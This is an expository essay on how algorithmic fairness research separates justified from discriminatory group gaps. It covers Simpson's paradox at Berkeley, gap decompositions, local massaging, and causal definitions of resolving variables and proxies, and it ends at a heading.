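# Resolving variables and unresolved discrimination: which correlations between a sensitive attribute and an outcome count as bias

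## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Groups defined by sex, race, age or religion often differ in how often their members are admitted to university, repay loans, earn high wages, are rearrested or fall ill. Discrimination causes some of these differences, others have causes that most people would accept, and many have both kinds of cause. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies discrimination by statistical models, have to separate these causes because a model fitted to past records tends to reproduce the correlations in them, whether or not they are acceptable. The problem is older than machine learning, and its standard example comes from university admissions.

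### Berkeley, 1973

In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, received 12,763 applications for graduate study in 101 departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large in a pool of that size. To find its source, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (*Science*, 1975) compared men and women within each department, since each department chose its own students, and the disadvantage for women disappeared. Of the 85 departments they compared, four admitted women at a significantly lower rate than men, and six admitted men at a significantly lower rate than women. When they pooled the departments' figures and adjusted for how selective each department was, they found a small advantage for women.

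The six largest departments are enough to see how this can happen.

| Department | Women applying | Men applying | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% |
| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% |
| All six | 1,835 | 2,691 | 30% | 45% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments and a far lower rate overall. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants; about half the men applied to one of those two, and only 7% of the women did. A group's overall rate is an average of its departmental rates, weighted by where its members applied:

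P(admitted | sex) = Σ P(admitted | department, sex) × P(department | sex), summed over departments.

Men and women had similar admission rates within departments but applied to very different mixes of departments. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) removed this difference by weighting each sex's department admission rates by the department's share of all 4,526 applicants. With these weights, the overall admission rate is 39% for men and 43% for women.

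Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs when combining subgroups removes or reverses a trend that appears within them. The arithmetic is unremarkable, but it is hard to decide which of the two comparisons answers the question about discrimination.

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell thought that the departmental comparison largely cleared the admissions committees, but not everyone. Women, they wrote, were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward fields that were more crowded, less well funded and worse for later employment. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) builds on that remark. Applicants have some say over where they apply, but none over the gender norms they grew up with or the scarcity of women in a profession, so one can judge the overall result unfair without faulting the committees. The same table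 could also arise if the departments were at fault. A department that had a reputation for treating women badly, or advertised its programme in a way that put them off, would receive few applications from women and could then admit those few at the same rate as men.

When does a variable such as department justify a difference between groups, and when does it only hide one? Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call a variable that justifies the difference a "resolving variable". The rest of the subject is largely a debate over which variables qualify.

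### Attribute, label, predictor, gap

A *sensitive attribute*, written A, is a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not improperly depend. The *label*, Y, is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and the *predictor*, R, is the model's output, either a score or a yes-or-no guess. The *gap* is the difference between groups in the average label or the average prediction. In a model built from the 1973 files to forecast admission, A would be sex, Y the committee's decision and R the forecast, and the gap in the label would be 44.2 − 34.6 = 9.6 percentage points. The label can differ from what people care about. For example, rearrest records depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

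If the programmer deleted the column for sex, the model would still have the department, and its predictions would still show much of the gap. Deletion achieves even less in larger data sets. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One visit reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, but a model can combine the many weak correlations in a full browsing history to predict it accurately. If sex helped to predict the label before the deletion, a model with enough other inputs can still use it without the column.

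### Drawing the causes

Talk of excusing or hiding a gap is talk about causes, and researchers usually set out their causal assumptions in a *causal graph*. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The usual graph for Berkeley has three arrows:

- sex → department, since men and women applied to different fields;
- department → admission, since some departments were harder to enter;
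- sex → admission, for any use that a committee made of the applicant's sex itself.

A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. Two such paths run from sex to admission, one directly and one through department. Department is a *mediator* because sex influences it and it influences the outcome. Kilbertus and colleagues define a directed path as *blocked* by a set of variables if at least one variable in the set lies on the path between its two ends. Department therefore blocks the path sex → department → admission, but not the path sex → admission, which has no variable between its ends.

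A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither influences the other. At Berkeley, an applicant's state of residence might have affected both the choice of department and the chance of admission, which would make it a confounder. The statistician William Kruskal raised this possibility with Bickel. Bhadane and colleagues find that once the graph allows for such an unrecorded confounder, the fairness of the decisions is "undecidable" from the available data.

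The distinction between mediators and confounders matters because an analyst adjusts for both with the same arithmetic, but the result means something different in each case. In a well-known medical comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better both among patients with small stones, 93% to 87%, and among patients with large stones, 73% to 69%. Doctors had tended to send the difficult cases to surgery. Stone size influenced both the treatment and the result, so it was a confounder, and comparing patients with stones of similar size gives a fairer estimate of surgery's effect. The Berkeley figures follow a similar pattern, but the causes differ. Treatment did not affect the size of anyone's stone, whereas sex did influence the choice of department, which makes department a mediator. Comparing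 within departments therefore removes one of the routes by which being a woman lowered the chance of admission. The arithmetic is the same whether or not that route was innocent and ought to be removed.

Causal graphs also let us distinguish *observing* a value from *setting* it. Observing the applicants to department A means looking at people who chose it, with whatever interests, schooling and preparation led them there. Setting the department to A would mean sending applicants there regardless of those factors, say by lottery. In the graph, we set a variable by erasing every arrow that points into it and fixing its value. This is written do(D = d), while conditioning on an observed value is written D = d.

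Loftus and colleagues show the difference in a model with three equations. Let Z be a confounder, X the variable of interest and Y the outcome, with

Z = U₁, X = αZ + U₂, Y = βX + γZ + U₃,

where the U's are independent random disturbances with mean 0 and variance 1, all normally distributed. If someone sets X to the value x, the average of Y is βx, which is the true effect of X. If someone merely observes X = x, that value is also evidence about Z, because a high X tends to come with a high Z, and Z raises Y by itself. The average of Y among such cases is (β + αγ/(1 + α²))x. With α, β and γ all equal to 1, an observer sees a slope of 1.5 where the effect is 1. With β equal to 0, so that X does nothing at all, the observer still sees a slope of 0.5.

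It is less clear what it would mean to set a person's sex or race. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, proposed a thought experiment for Berkeley in which women keep their choice of department and change only the sex they enter on the application form. This intervention is well defined, and one could carry it out with fictitious applications. It tests the arrow from sex to admission, but not the arrow from sex to department, which stands for twenty years of upbringing and education that changing the form would not alter. Kilbertus and colleagues regard interventions on traits as deeply rooted as gender or race as "notoriously difficult to conceptualize", especially for a single individual.

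### Three statistical criteria

Much of the work on fair prediction states its requirements in terms of probabilities, without causal graphs. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, but most are versions of three. In the formulas below, a and b stand for any two groups, and each equation must hold for every value of r and y.

*Demographic parity* holds when the prediction is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute:

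P(R = r | A = a) = P(R = r | A = b).

Demographic parity allows no dependence on A, whatever its origin. Berkeley's 1973 admissions decisions would have failed this criterion. Departments would have had to admit women at clearly higher rates than men to meet it without any change in who applied where. Demographic parity is also weaker protection than it looks. *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen hires do worse on the job, and their group acquires a bad record through no fault of its own.

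*Equalized odds* holds when the prediction is independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same label:

P(R = r | Y = y, A = a) = P(R = r | Y = y, A = b).

This condition allows a gap in predictions between groups to the extent that it comes from a gap in the label. For yes-or-no predictions, it requires equal error rates across groups. In lending, for example, people who would repay are refused at the same rate in every group, and people who would default are approved at the same rate in every group.

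*Calibration* holds when people with the same score have the same rate of the label in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b).

Calibration allows any dependence on A as long as a given score means the same thing for everyone. This condition is often easy to meet. In the textbook's example, a standard model trained to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, even though nothing was done to make it fair.

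When groups differ in how often the label occurs, a predictor that makes mistakes cannot in general satisfy both equalized odds and calibration. Suppose half of group a and a fifth of group b would repay a loan. In both groups, a lender's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so it satisfies equalized odds. But 80% of the approved members of group a repay (40 out of every 50), compared with half of those in group b (16 out of every 32), so the model is not calibrated. It also violates demographic parity, because it approves 50% of group a and 32% of group b. The public dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, involved the same conflict. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score violated equalized odds and accused its maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination. Northpointe correctly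 answered that the score was calibrated.

Equalized odds and calibration share another weakness. As Loftus and colleagues point out, a predictor can satisfy either one and still preserve a bias already present in the label. A model that copied every one of Berkeley's admissions decisions would satisfy both, even if the committees had rejected women out of spite.

None of the three formulas includes department. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell's comparison resembles equalized odds, but it uses another variable W (here, department) in place of the label. It requires people with the same W to have the same chance of acceptance in every group, so the choice of W determines how much of the gap counts as discrimination.

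### Two ways to go wrong

There are two ways to go wrong in choosing which correlations to remove. The first is to remove a legitimate one. *Classification* gives the example of medication, where the right prescription sometimes differs on average between racial groups because race correlates with underlying causes that matter for treatment. A system forced to prescribe independently of race would give some patients the wrong drug, and those patients could well belong to the group the rule was meant to protect.

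The opposite error is to keep a discriminatory correlation. An employer who wants to exclude a group with less schooling can demand a degree for a job that does not need one. Among applicants with the same education, the employer then hires from every group at the same rate, so an auditor who uses education as W will find no gap.

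## Splitting a gap into an explained and an unexplained part

Once we decide that a variable W may justify a difference between groups, we can split the gap into two parts. One part exists because the groups differ in W, and the other remains between people with the same W. Demographers and economists worked out how to compute this split decades before anyone applied it to machine learning.

### Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder

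A population can have a high death rate because people of every age die at a high rate, or because many of its people are old. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for separating these causes. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate it for a variable with categories k, such as age bands. If s(k) is the share of a group's members in category k, and p(k) is the rate of the outcome among them, then the gap between groups a and b is

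Σ [s_a(k) − s_b(k)] × ½[p_a(k) + p_b(k)] + Σ ½[s_a(k) + s_b(k)] × [p_a(k) − p_b(k)],

summed over the categories. The first sum is the part due to composition. It compares how the two groups spread over the categories and weights each category by the average of the two groups' rates. The second sum is the part due to different rates inside the categories. Together they equal the gap exactly. Since the formula needs only shares and rates, a researcher can apply it to published tables without seeing anyone's individual record.

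The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder did something similar for wages in separate papers in 1973, neither of them citing Kitagawa. They fitted one regression for each group and divided the difference in average wages into

(x̄_m − x̄_f)b* + x̄_m(b_m − b*) + x̄_f(b* − b_f).

Here x̄ is a group's average characteristics, such as years of schooling, b is the group's wage return on them, and b* is a reference return that the analyst chooses. The first term is the explained part. The rest arises when men and women earn different returns on the same characteristics, and Oaxaca interpreted it as the effect of discrimination. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the regression method reproduces Kitagawa's figures when the outcome is yes-or-no, all the characteristics are categorical, and both calculations use the same reference.

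### Two programmes and 2,000 applicants

Around 2010, the available methods for training a fair classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes, such as accept and reject) required equal acceptance rates for men and women, so they treated the whole gap between those rates as discrimination. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) argued that these methods remove too much of the gap, and that training should remove only the part that an accepted explanatory variable cannot account for.

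They assume that a decision-maker scores each candidate objectively on qualifications, adds a fixed bonus if the candidate is a man, subtracts the same amount if the candidate is a woman, and accepts everyone above a threshold. The bias then changes the decision only for candidates near the threshold.

Their example is an invented university with two programmes, where programme is the explanatory variable. A thousand women and a thousand men apply.

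| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 | 50 | 70 | 360 |
| Acceptance rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Corrected rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Accepted at the corrected rate | 160 | 40 | 80 | 320 |

In total the university accepts 410 men (41%) and 190 women (19%), a gap of 22 percentage points. To find the explained part, one has to know what rate each programme would have had if it had treated the sexes alike. Žliobaitė and colleagues take the average of the men's rate and the women's rate, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates the university would have accepted

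- 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36% of the men,
- 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% of the women.

A gap of 12 points would therefore have existed without any bias, because most women applied to the programme that was harder to enter. The other 10 points are unexplained and match the table, in which each programme accepts women at a rate 10 points below the men's.

In general, with m and f for men and women, e for a value of the explanatory variable and + for acceptance:

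D_all = P(+ | m) − P(+ | f)

P*(+ | e) = ½[P(+ | e, m) + P(+ | e, f)]

D_expl = Σ [P(e | m) − P(e | f)] × P*(+ | e), summed over the values of e

D_bad = D_all − D_expl

The formula for D_expl is the first sum in Kitagawa's decomposition, although the 2011 paper does not cite her.

### Which rate to use as the reference

Each programme's actual acceptance rate could serve as the reference instead of the average. Medicine accepted 170 of its 1,000 applicants (17%) and computer science 430 of 1,000 (43%). With these pooled rates, the explained part grows to 0.6 × (43 − 17) = 15.6 points and the unexplained part shrinks to 6.4, though the committees' decisions are the same.

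The pooled rates already contain the bias. Most applicants to medicine were women, so the penalty on women pulled its rate down from 20% to 17%. Most applicants to computer science were men, so the bonus for men pushed its rate up from 40% to 43%. Suppose the university automated its decisions and accepted 17% of each sex in medicine and 43% of each sex in computer science. It would treat men and women identically within each programme, but the overall gap would be 3.6 points wider than the 12 points that their choice of programme explains, because medicine would still have a lower acceptance rate as a result of attracting more women. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this *redlining*, a term for lenders' use of a neighbourhood or postal code as a stand-in for race.

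Labour economists met the same problem in wage regressions. Elder, Goddeeris and Haider (2010), in *Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions*, showed that a common decomposition based on pooled data systematically overstates how much of the gap the observed characteristics explain, and so understates the unexplained part. They found that the coefficient on a group indicator, in an ordinary regression that also includes the characteristics, is a much simpler measure of the unexplained gap and works well. In the two-programme example, that coefficient is 10 points.

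The use of the average is also open to dispute. In this example, using only the men's rates or only the women's would also give 12 explained points, but only because the bias is equally large in both programmes. If computer science had accepted 25% of its female applicants instead of 35%, the total gap would be 24 points. The explained part would then be 12 points using the men's rates, 6 using the women's and 9 using the average.

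Averaging also changes the size of the programmes. Medicine would take 200 people instead of 170, and computer science 400 instead of 430. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept this because they are considering candidates who arrive one at a time and all receive a loan or a salary grade if they qualify. They concede that holding the numbers fixed may be more reasonable where places are limited, as in university admissions, so averaging fits their own admissions example rather badly.

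### Deleting the column, or equalising everything

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested what a model learns from such records by generating 10,000 men and 10,000 women with random test scores from 1 to 100. In one scenario, the programme had no effect on admission. Men received 5 extra points, women lost 5, and everyone who ended above 70 got in, so a man needed a score of at least 66 and a woman at least 76. They then deleted sex from the data and trained a decision tree, a model that classifies cases through a sequence of simple questions, on programme and test score alone. The tree still learned the bias through programme. The effect was strong when programme and sex were closely related and vanished when men and women made the same choices.

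This happens because the biased rule accepted men who scored between 66 and 75 but refused women with the same scores. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men choose medicine. In this score range, most applicants to medicine are women whom the rule refused, and most applicants to computer science are men whom it accepted. A tree without sex as an input therefore best matches the rule's decisions by requiring a score of 76 for medicine and 66 for computer science. It then accepts 33% of the men and 27% of the women, and this difference arises only from its separate thresholds for the two programmes.

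The tests on real people used data from two censuses. One source, the Adult data set from the 1994 US census, is the field's usual test case. Of the 33 methods surveyed in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023), 32 were tested on it. The task is to predict who has a high income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women do (the 2011 paper prints these figures as average incomes in thousands of dollars, apparently by mistake). Men work an average of 42.4 hours a week, and women 36.4.

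Žliobaitė and colleagues treated each of the other attributes in turn as the explanatory one. Race explained none of the income gap between the sexes, as expected, because men and women have much the same racial make-up. Age and working hours explained some of it. Family relationship explained a great deal, but its values include "husband" and "wife", so it nearly duplicates the sex attribute. The researchers left it to lawyers to say whether such a variable could justify a difference in income.

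Deleting the sex column left a clear unexplained gap in the predictions for the Adult dataset. Two older methods, which alter the training data until men and women have equal acceptance rates, overcorrected. One of them reduced the total gap in Adult to zero, but with marital status as the explanatory variable, the unexplained gap reversed and the predictions disfavoured men. The reversal was smaller with working hours or age as the explanatory variable. In the 2001 Dutch census, where the task was to classify 60,420 records as high-income or low-income occupations, both methods overcorrected when education level was the explanatory variable.

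How serious the reversal is depends on which explanation one accepts. It was modest for working hours, the more persuasive explanation, and sharp for marital status, which is a doubtful reason for a difference in pay. Two of the same researchers, Kamiran and Žliobaitė, later gave marital status alongside gender as an example of a factor that law or experts might class as discriminatory (*Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, 2013).

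### Repairing the training data

To be free of the unexplained part, a classifier must accept men and women at the same rate within each value of the explanatory variable, and that rate must be the corrected one, P*. A classifier with equal rates that differ from P* could still redline. Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed two ways of altering the training data so that a model learns to meet both conditions. They call the methods local because each works separately within every value of the explanatory variable.

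*Local massaging* changes some of the recorded decisions:

1. Split the records by the explanatory variable, here into medicine and computer science.
2. In each part, train a model to estimate every applicant's probability of acceptance, and use it to rank the men and the women separately.
3. Count how many decisions separate each group from the corrected rate. For women in medicine this is 800 × (20% − 15%) = 40, and for men in medicine 200 × (25% − 20%) = 10.
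4. Change the labels of the 40 rejected women who came closest to acceptance, and of the 10 accepted men who came closest to rejection.
5. Train the final classifier on the altered records.

In computer science, the method changes the labels of 10 women and 40 men, which brings the total to 100 of the 2,000 decisions. It picks borderline cases because, under the assumed model of discrimination, bias determined those people's outcomes.

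*Local preferential sampling* changes how often records appear without changing their labels. Among women applying to medicine, it deletes rejected applicants just below the boundary and duplicates accepted ones just above it. Among men, it does the reverse. Raising the women's acceptance rate in medicine to 20% takes 40 deletions and 40 duplications. The paper's pseudocode specifies half as many of each, which would raise the rate only to 17.5%.

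On Adult, both methods cut the unexplained gap in a decision tree's predictions to nearly zero for every explanatory variable tested, except when massaging used family relationship. They did less well on the Dutch census, where few attributes correlate strongly with sex. Accuracy fell by 5% at most, and some loss was inevitable because the researchers measured accuracy against the original, biased labels. These results show that the methods do what they were designed to do, but cannot show that the corrected rates they use are right, because the measure of success uses the same rates.

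A real salary decision would involve several explanatory variables at once, such as hours and experience. Splitting the records by every combination soon leaves each person alone in a category, and the unexplained gap disappears because there is nobody to compare them to. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore grouped similar people in the Adult dataset into 5 to 16 clusters, without using sex or the attributes most closely tied to it to form the clusters. The older methods again overcorrected, while the local methods left almost no unexplained gap between men and women in the same cluster.

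### Conditional statistical parity

The requirement of equal treatment within categories has become a standard fairness criterion under the name *conditional statistical parity*. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces it to a 2013 paper by Kamiran and colleagues. For a yes-or-no prediction it holds when

P(R = 1 | W = w, A = a) = P(R = 1 | W = w, A = b)

for every value w of the variables that count as legitimate. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give the example of a court that detains black and white defendants at equal rates among those with the same number of prior convictions. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, regard parity of this kind as the general form of non-discrimination. If W is empty, the formula becomes demographic parity, and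 if W is the label, it becomes equalized odds.

The criterion is weaker than the 2011 method because it requires equal rates within each category but doesn't specify what those rates should be. The automated university that accepted 17% in medicine and 43% in computer science would therefore satisfy it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe local massaging as keeping the overall proportion in each category unchanged. That amounts to using the pooled rates, which Žliobaitė and colleagues had rejected because they lead to redlining.

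Satisfying the criterion is also different from ignoring race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues looked for the detention rule that satisfies the criterion and does the most for public safety, net of the costs of detention. They proved that this rule sets a separate risk threshold for each combination of race and legitimate factors. Among defendants with two prior convictions, for example, the court might detain black defendants above one level of risk and white defendants above another.

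### Testing a ranking

With one or two categorical variables, an auditor can check conditional parity from a table. But a ranking of job applicants may depend on dozens of features, many of them continuous, so no two applicants match exactly. Ritov and colleagues proposed a statistical test for conditional parity. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), presents a more recent test, CONDOR, developed with Abrate, Vitale and Bonchi. CONDOR requires only the finished ranking and the applicants' attributes, not access to the model that produced the ranking.

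CONDOR first computes how similar each pair of people is in their task-relevant features, in their sensitive attributes and in their rank. It then removes whatever the task-relevant features predict from the similarities in rank and in sensitive attributes. A score between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the two remainders are associated. To judge whether the score could be due to chance, the auditor generates artificial sensitive attributes, typically a thousand sets, from a model that uses only the task-relevant features, and computes the score for each set. If at most 5% of the artificial scores are at least as high as the real one, the auditor concludes that the ranking depends on the sensitive attribute in a way the task-relevant features do not explain.

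In simulations with 1,000 people, CONDOR detected direct influence of the sensitive attribute when it existed and reported none when it didn't. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the sensitive attribute with random noise in rankings built from the COMPAS and Adult data, CONDOR found no dependence, while two of the three rival tests reported one. They also ran CONDOR on five real data sets, using the recorded outcome as the ranking. Most sensitive attributes showed no influence, but race in Adult showed a direct one. These results depend on which features the auditor classifies as task-relevant and which as protected. The Adult audit counted twelve features as task-relevant and two as protected, so nearly any recorded feature could be used to justify a difference.

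Ferrara pairs this test with an ordinary test of whether rank and sensitive attribute are related at all. If neither test finds a dependence, the ranking passes. If only the ordinary test does, the influence runs through the task-relevant features, and if both do, the influence is direct. The fourth combination, a dependence that appears only after allowing for the features, can occur when opposite influences cancel, although Ferrara's theorem classifies it as "causally impossible". If a quarter of the women and three-quarters of the men at the two-programme university had applied to medicine, with the acceptance rates unchanged, 30% of each sex would have got in overall, but each programme would still have accepted women at a rate 10 percentage points below the men's.

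### What the split takes for granted

Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that the law or a domain expert specifies the explanatory variable, which cannot be determined by this arithmetic. They say there is in general "no objective truth" about which attribute is the more reasonable choice.

The formulas also assume that all the discrimination in the historical records is direct, meaning that the decision-maker reacted to sex itself. If the invented university had kept medicine small because it was a women's subject, the formulas would count the resulting gap as explained. The same would happen with any explanatory variable that is itself a product of bias.

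Treating the unexplained part as discrimination also assumes that men and women in the same programme are equally qualified. If they are not, some of the 10 points reflects an unrecorded difference in qualifications. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender differences in the United Kingdom, includes the contribution of unobserved factors in its unexplained component. An unexplained gap can therefore overstate or understate discrimination.

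The same study notes that the Oaxaca-Blinder method assumes no causal order among the variables, so it cannot tell a mediator from a confounder. Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, consider the lack of a causal graph the main drawback of earlier methods, because without one those methods cannot separate the effects of discrimination from everything else that correlates with it.

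## Resolving variables and proxies in a causal graph

A causal graph lets an analyst judge each route by which sex affects a decision, as well as measure how much of a gap a chosen variable accounts for. Kilbertus and colleagues used such graphs to define discrimination in two ways. Under the first definition, any influence of the sensitive attribute counts as discrimination unless it passes through a variable someone has approved. Under the second, only influence that passes through a variable someone has ruled out counts.

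### A hiring graph

Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applicants. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, draw a graph in which an applicant's sex influences education and hobbies, and all three influence the hiring decision. They regard education as a fair reason for a difference in hiring, and hobbies as a stand-in for sex. A similar graph in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also has work experience. Put together, these give four directed paths:

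- sex → score
- sex → education → score
- sex → hobby → score
- sex → experience → score

The hobby path is plausible because a hobby can reveal an applicant's sex, as when she mentions captaining the women's chess team. *Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Amazon began building a system to score CVs in 2014, trained it on ten years of recruiting data, and found by 2015 that it favoured men. Amazon edited the system to ignore gender but had no guarantee that nothing else in a CV revealed it, and dropped the project in 2017.

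A *resolving variable* is one that the sensitive attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Whether a variable is resolving is a human judgement that the data cannot confirm. Kilbertus's doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), gives the example of an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin but may still require certain language skills, although these often depend on where a person comes from.

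A variable V exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if V is not resolving and at least one directed path from A to V passes through no resolving variable. With education as the only resolving variable, the hiring score exhibits unresolved discrimination along three of the four paths. Two of the model's inputs, hobby and experience, also exhibit it, since an arrow runs directly from sex to each. The simplest way to keep unresolved discrimination out of the score is therefore to give the model only education.

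A *proxy* is a variable that the sensitive attribute A influences and that we think should not affect the prediction. Kilbertus and colleagues mean something observable and clearly defined that correlates strongly with the attribute, such as a name, a visual feature or the language a family speaks at home. A variable V exhibits *potential proxy discrimination* if V is not a proxy and at least one directed path from A to V contains a proxy. If hobby is the only proxy, the score has one such path, sex → hobby → score.

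The word "potential" is there because a proxy can influence a score in two opposite ways that cancel out. A further definition therefore looks at the total effect. Writing H for the proxy, a predictor exhibits no *proxy discrimination* based on H if

P(R = r | do(H = h)) = P(R = r | do(H = h′))

for every r and every pair of values h and h′. If someone handed out hobbies to applicants by lottery, the scores would have the same distribution for every hobby. This definition avoids the puzzle of what it would mean to set a person's sex, because it intervenes on the proxy instead. An experimenter can easily change the name or the hobby on a CV.

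### Two defaults

Kilbertus and colleagues call the view behind unresolved discrimination *sceptical* and the view behind proxy discrimination *benevolent*. The two views lead to different conclusions about the hiring graph.

| Path | Sceptical default | Benevolent default |
|---|---|---|
| sex → education → score | acceptable | acceptable |
| sex → hobby → score | discriminatory | discriminatory |
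| sex → experience → score | discriminatory | acceptable |
| sex → score | discriminatory | acceptable, unless recorded sex counts as a proxy |

A sceptic and a benevolent analyst agree about education and hobby, which someone has classified, and disagree about experience, which nobody has. In the graph sex → experience → score, with no labels, the sceptic finds unresolved discrimination and the benevolent analyst finds nothing wrong. The choice of default therefore determines who has to make the argument. Under the sceptical default, the employer must show that the job requires experience, while under the benevolent one, a critic must show that experience is a proxy for sex. This matters a great deal for a model with hundreds of inputs, since most of them will never receive a label. Kilbertus and colleagues say in favour of the benevolent view that a sensitive attribute can influence a graph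 in complex ways, so ruling out all but a few designated features may be too restrictive, but they do not say which view is right.

The last row of the table shows an oddity of the definition. A direct arrow has no variable between its ends, so no proxy can lie on it, and the benevolent default allows it. Salimi and colleagues fix this in their restatement by allowing the sensitive attribute itself to be a proxy.

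The benevolent default can be stricter than the sceptical one. For example, earlier employers may have turned away applicants with foreign-sounding names, leaving them with less experience now. This creates the path ethnic origin → name → experience → score. If name is a proxy and experience is a resolving variable, a sceptic accepts the path because it contains a resolving variable, while a benevolent analyst objects because it contains a proxy.

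### Demographic parity and equalized odds as special cases

If no variable is resolving, a predictor is free of unresolved discrimination only if no directed path leads from the sensitive attribute to it. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as a causal analogue of demographic parity. The two conditions can differ because a confounder can make the attribute and the prediction correlate without a directed path between them. For example, if the region where people grow up affects both their religion and the quality of their schooling, a score based on schooling will correlate with religion even if religion has no influence on it. The score then violates demographic parity but satisfies the causal condition. A predictor can also satisfy demographic parity but violate the causal condition if the attribute influences it through two directed paths whose opposite effects cancel, leaving groups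 with equal average predictions.

If the true label is the only resolving variable, the attribute is allowed to influence the prediction only through the label, which gives a causal analogue of equalized odds. Suppose a disease is more common in men, and a test for it computes a score from the symptoms it causes. The path sex → disease → symptoms → score passes through the disease, which is the label, so the influence of sex along this path is resolved. If women with the disease also show different symptoms from men with it, a second path, sex → symptoms → score, is unresolved. The analogue is less useful when the label lies in the future. Whether an applicant repays a loan cannot influence the information the lender had beforehand, so no path to the score can pass through repayment. The condition is then as strict as it would be with no resolving variables.

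All these judgments depend on the causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that even when we know which variables are resolving, no statistical criterion based on the data alone can determine in general whether an optimal predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

### Removing one influence and keeping another

Dropping every input that exhibits unresolved discrimination is wasteful, because an input can carry both an influence we want to remove and one we want to keep. Suppose X is an interview rating, E is education on a numerical scale, and A is 1 for men and 0 for women. The interviewers respond to education, but they also give men an extra half point:

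X = 0.5A + 2E + N.

Here N is noise, which in this case means everything else that affects the rating, such as how well the applicant answered the questions. Education is resolving. A model that simply adds education and the rating gives

R = E + X = 3E + 0.5A + N,

so the half point passes straight into the score. To remove it, we can add a term cA to the model and choose c by the procedure of Kilbertus and colleagues:

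1. Intervene on education. Replace each applicant's E with a random draw from the education levels of all applicants, so that it no longer depends on sex. This cuts every path that runs through the resolving variable.
2. Write the score in terms of what remains: R = 3E + (0.5 + c)A + N.
3. Require the distribution of R to be the same for men and women. This holds when c = −0.5.
4. Restore the arrow from sex to education. The score is now R = 3E + N.

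A man and a woman who both have E = 4 and N = 1 get interview ratings of 9.5 and 9. Their uncorrected scores are 13.5 and 13, and their corrected scores are both 13. If men average one more unit of education than women, a 3-point gap remains in the average corrected score, and all of it comes through education.

In general, if X = αA + βE + N and the score is λ₁E + λ₂X + λ₃A, the terms in A cancel when λ₃ = −λ₂α. The analyst can then choose the λ₁ and λ₂ that best fit the label.

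The correction works only if the model has the applicant's sex as an input. Without it, the score is λ₁E + λ₂X, which contains 0.5λ₂A, and the only way to remove that term is to set λ₂ to zero and so drop the interview. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that this also cuts the path sex → education → rating → score, although education resolves it. In this example the employer could restore education's influence by tripling its weight, but could not recover N. Two women with E = 4, one who interviewed well (N = 1) and one who interviewed badly (N = −1), would have corrected scores of 13 and 11, but without the interview they would get the same score.

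A model may therefore need the sensitive attribute to avoid discriminating by it. Without the column for sex, the employer must either use a biased rating or drop the rating. The corrected model looks discriminatory because its formula subtracts half a point for every man. It also still exhibits unresolved discrimination as Kilbertus and colleagues define it, since neither sex → score nor sex → rating → score contains a resolving variable. The two influences cancel, but an auditor who checks only whether such paths exist will object to both.

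The correction also depends on the right coefficient. If the interviewers had favoured men by only 0.2 points, subtracting 0.5 would put men 0.3 points behind women with the same education and interview performance.

### Removing the influence of a proxy

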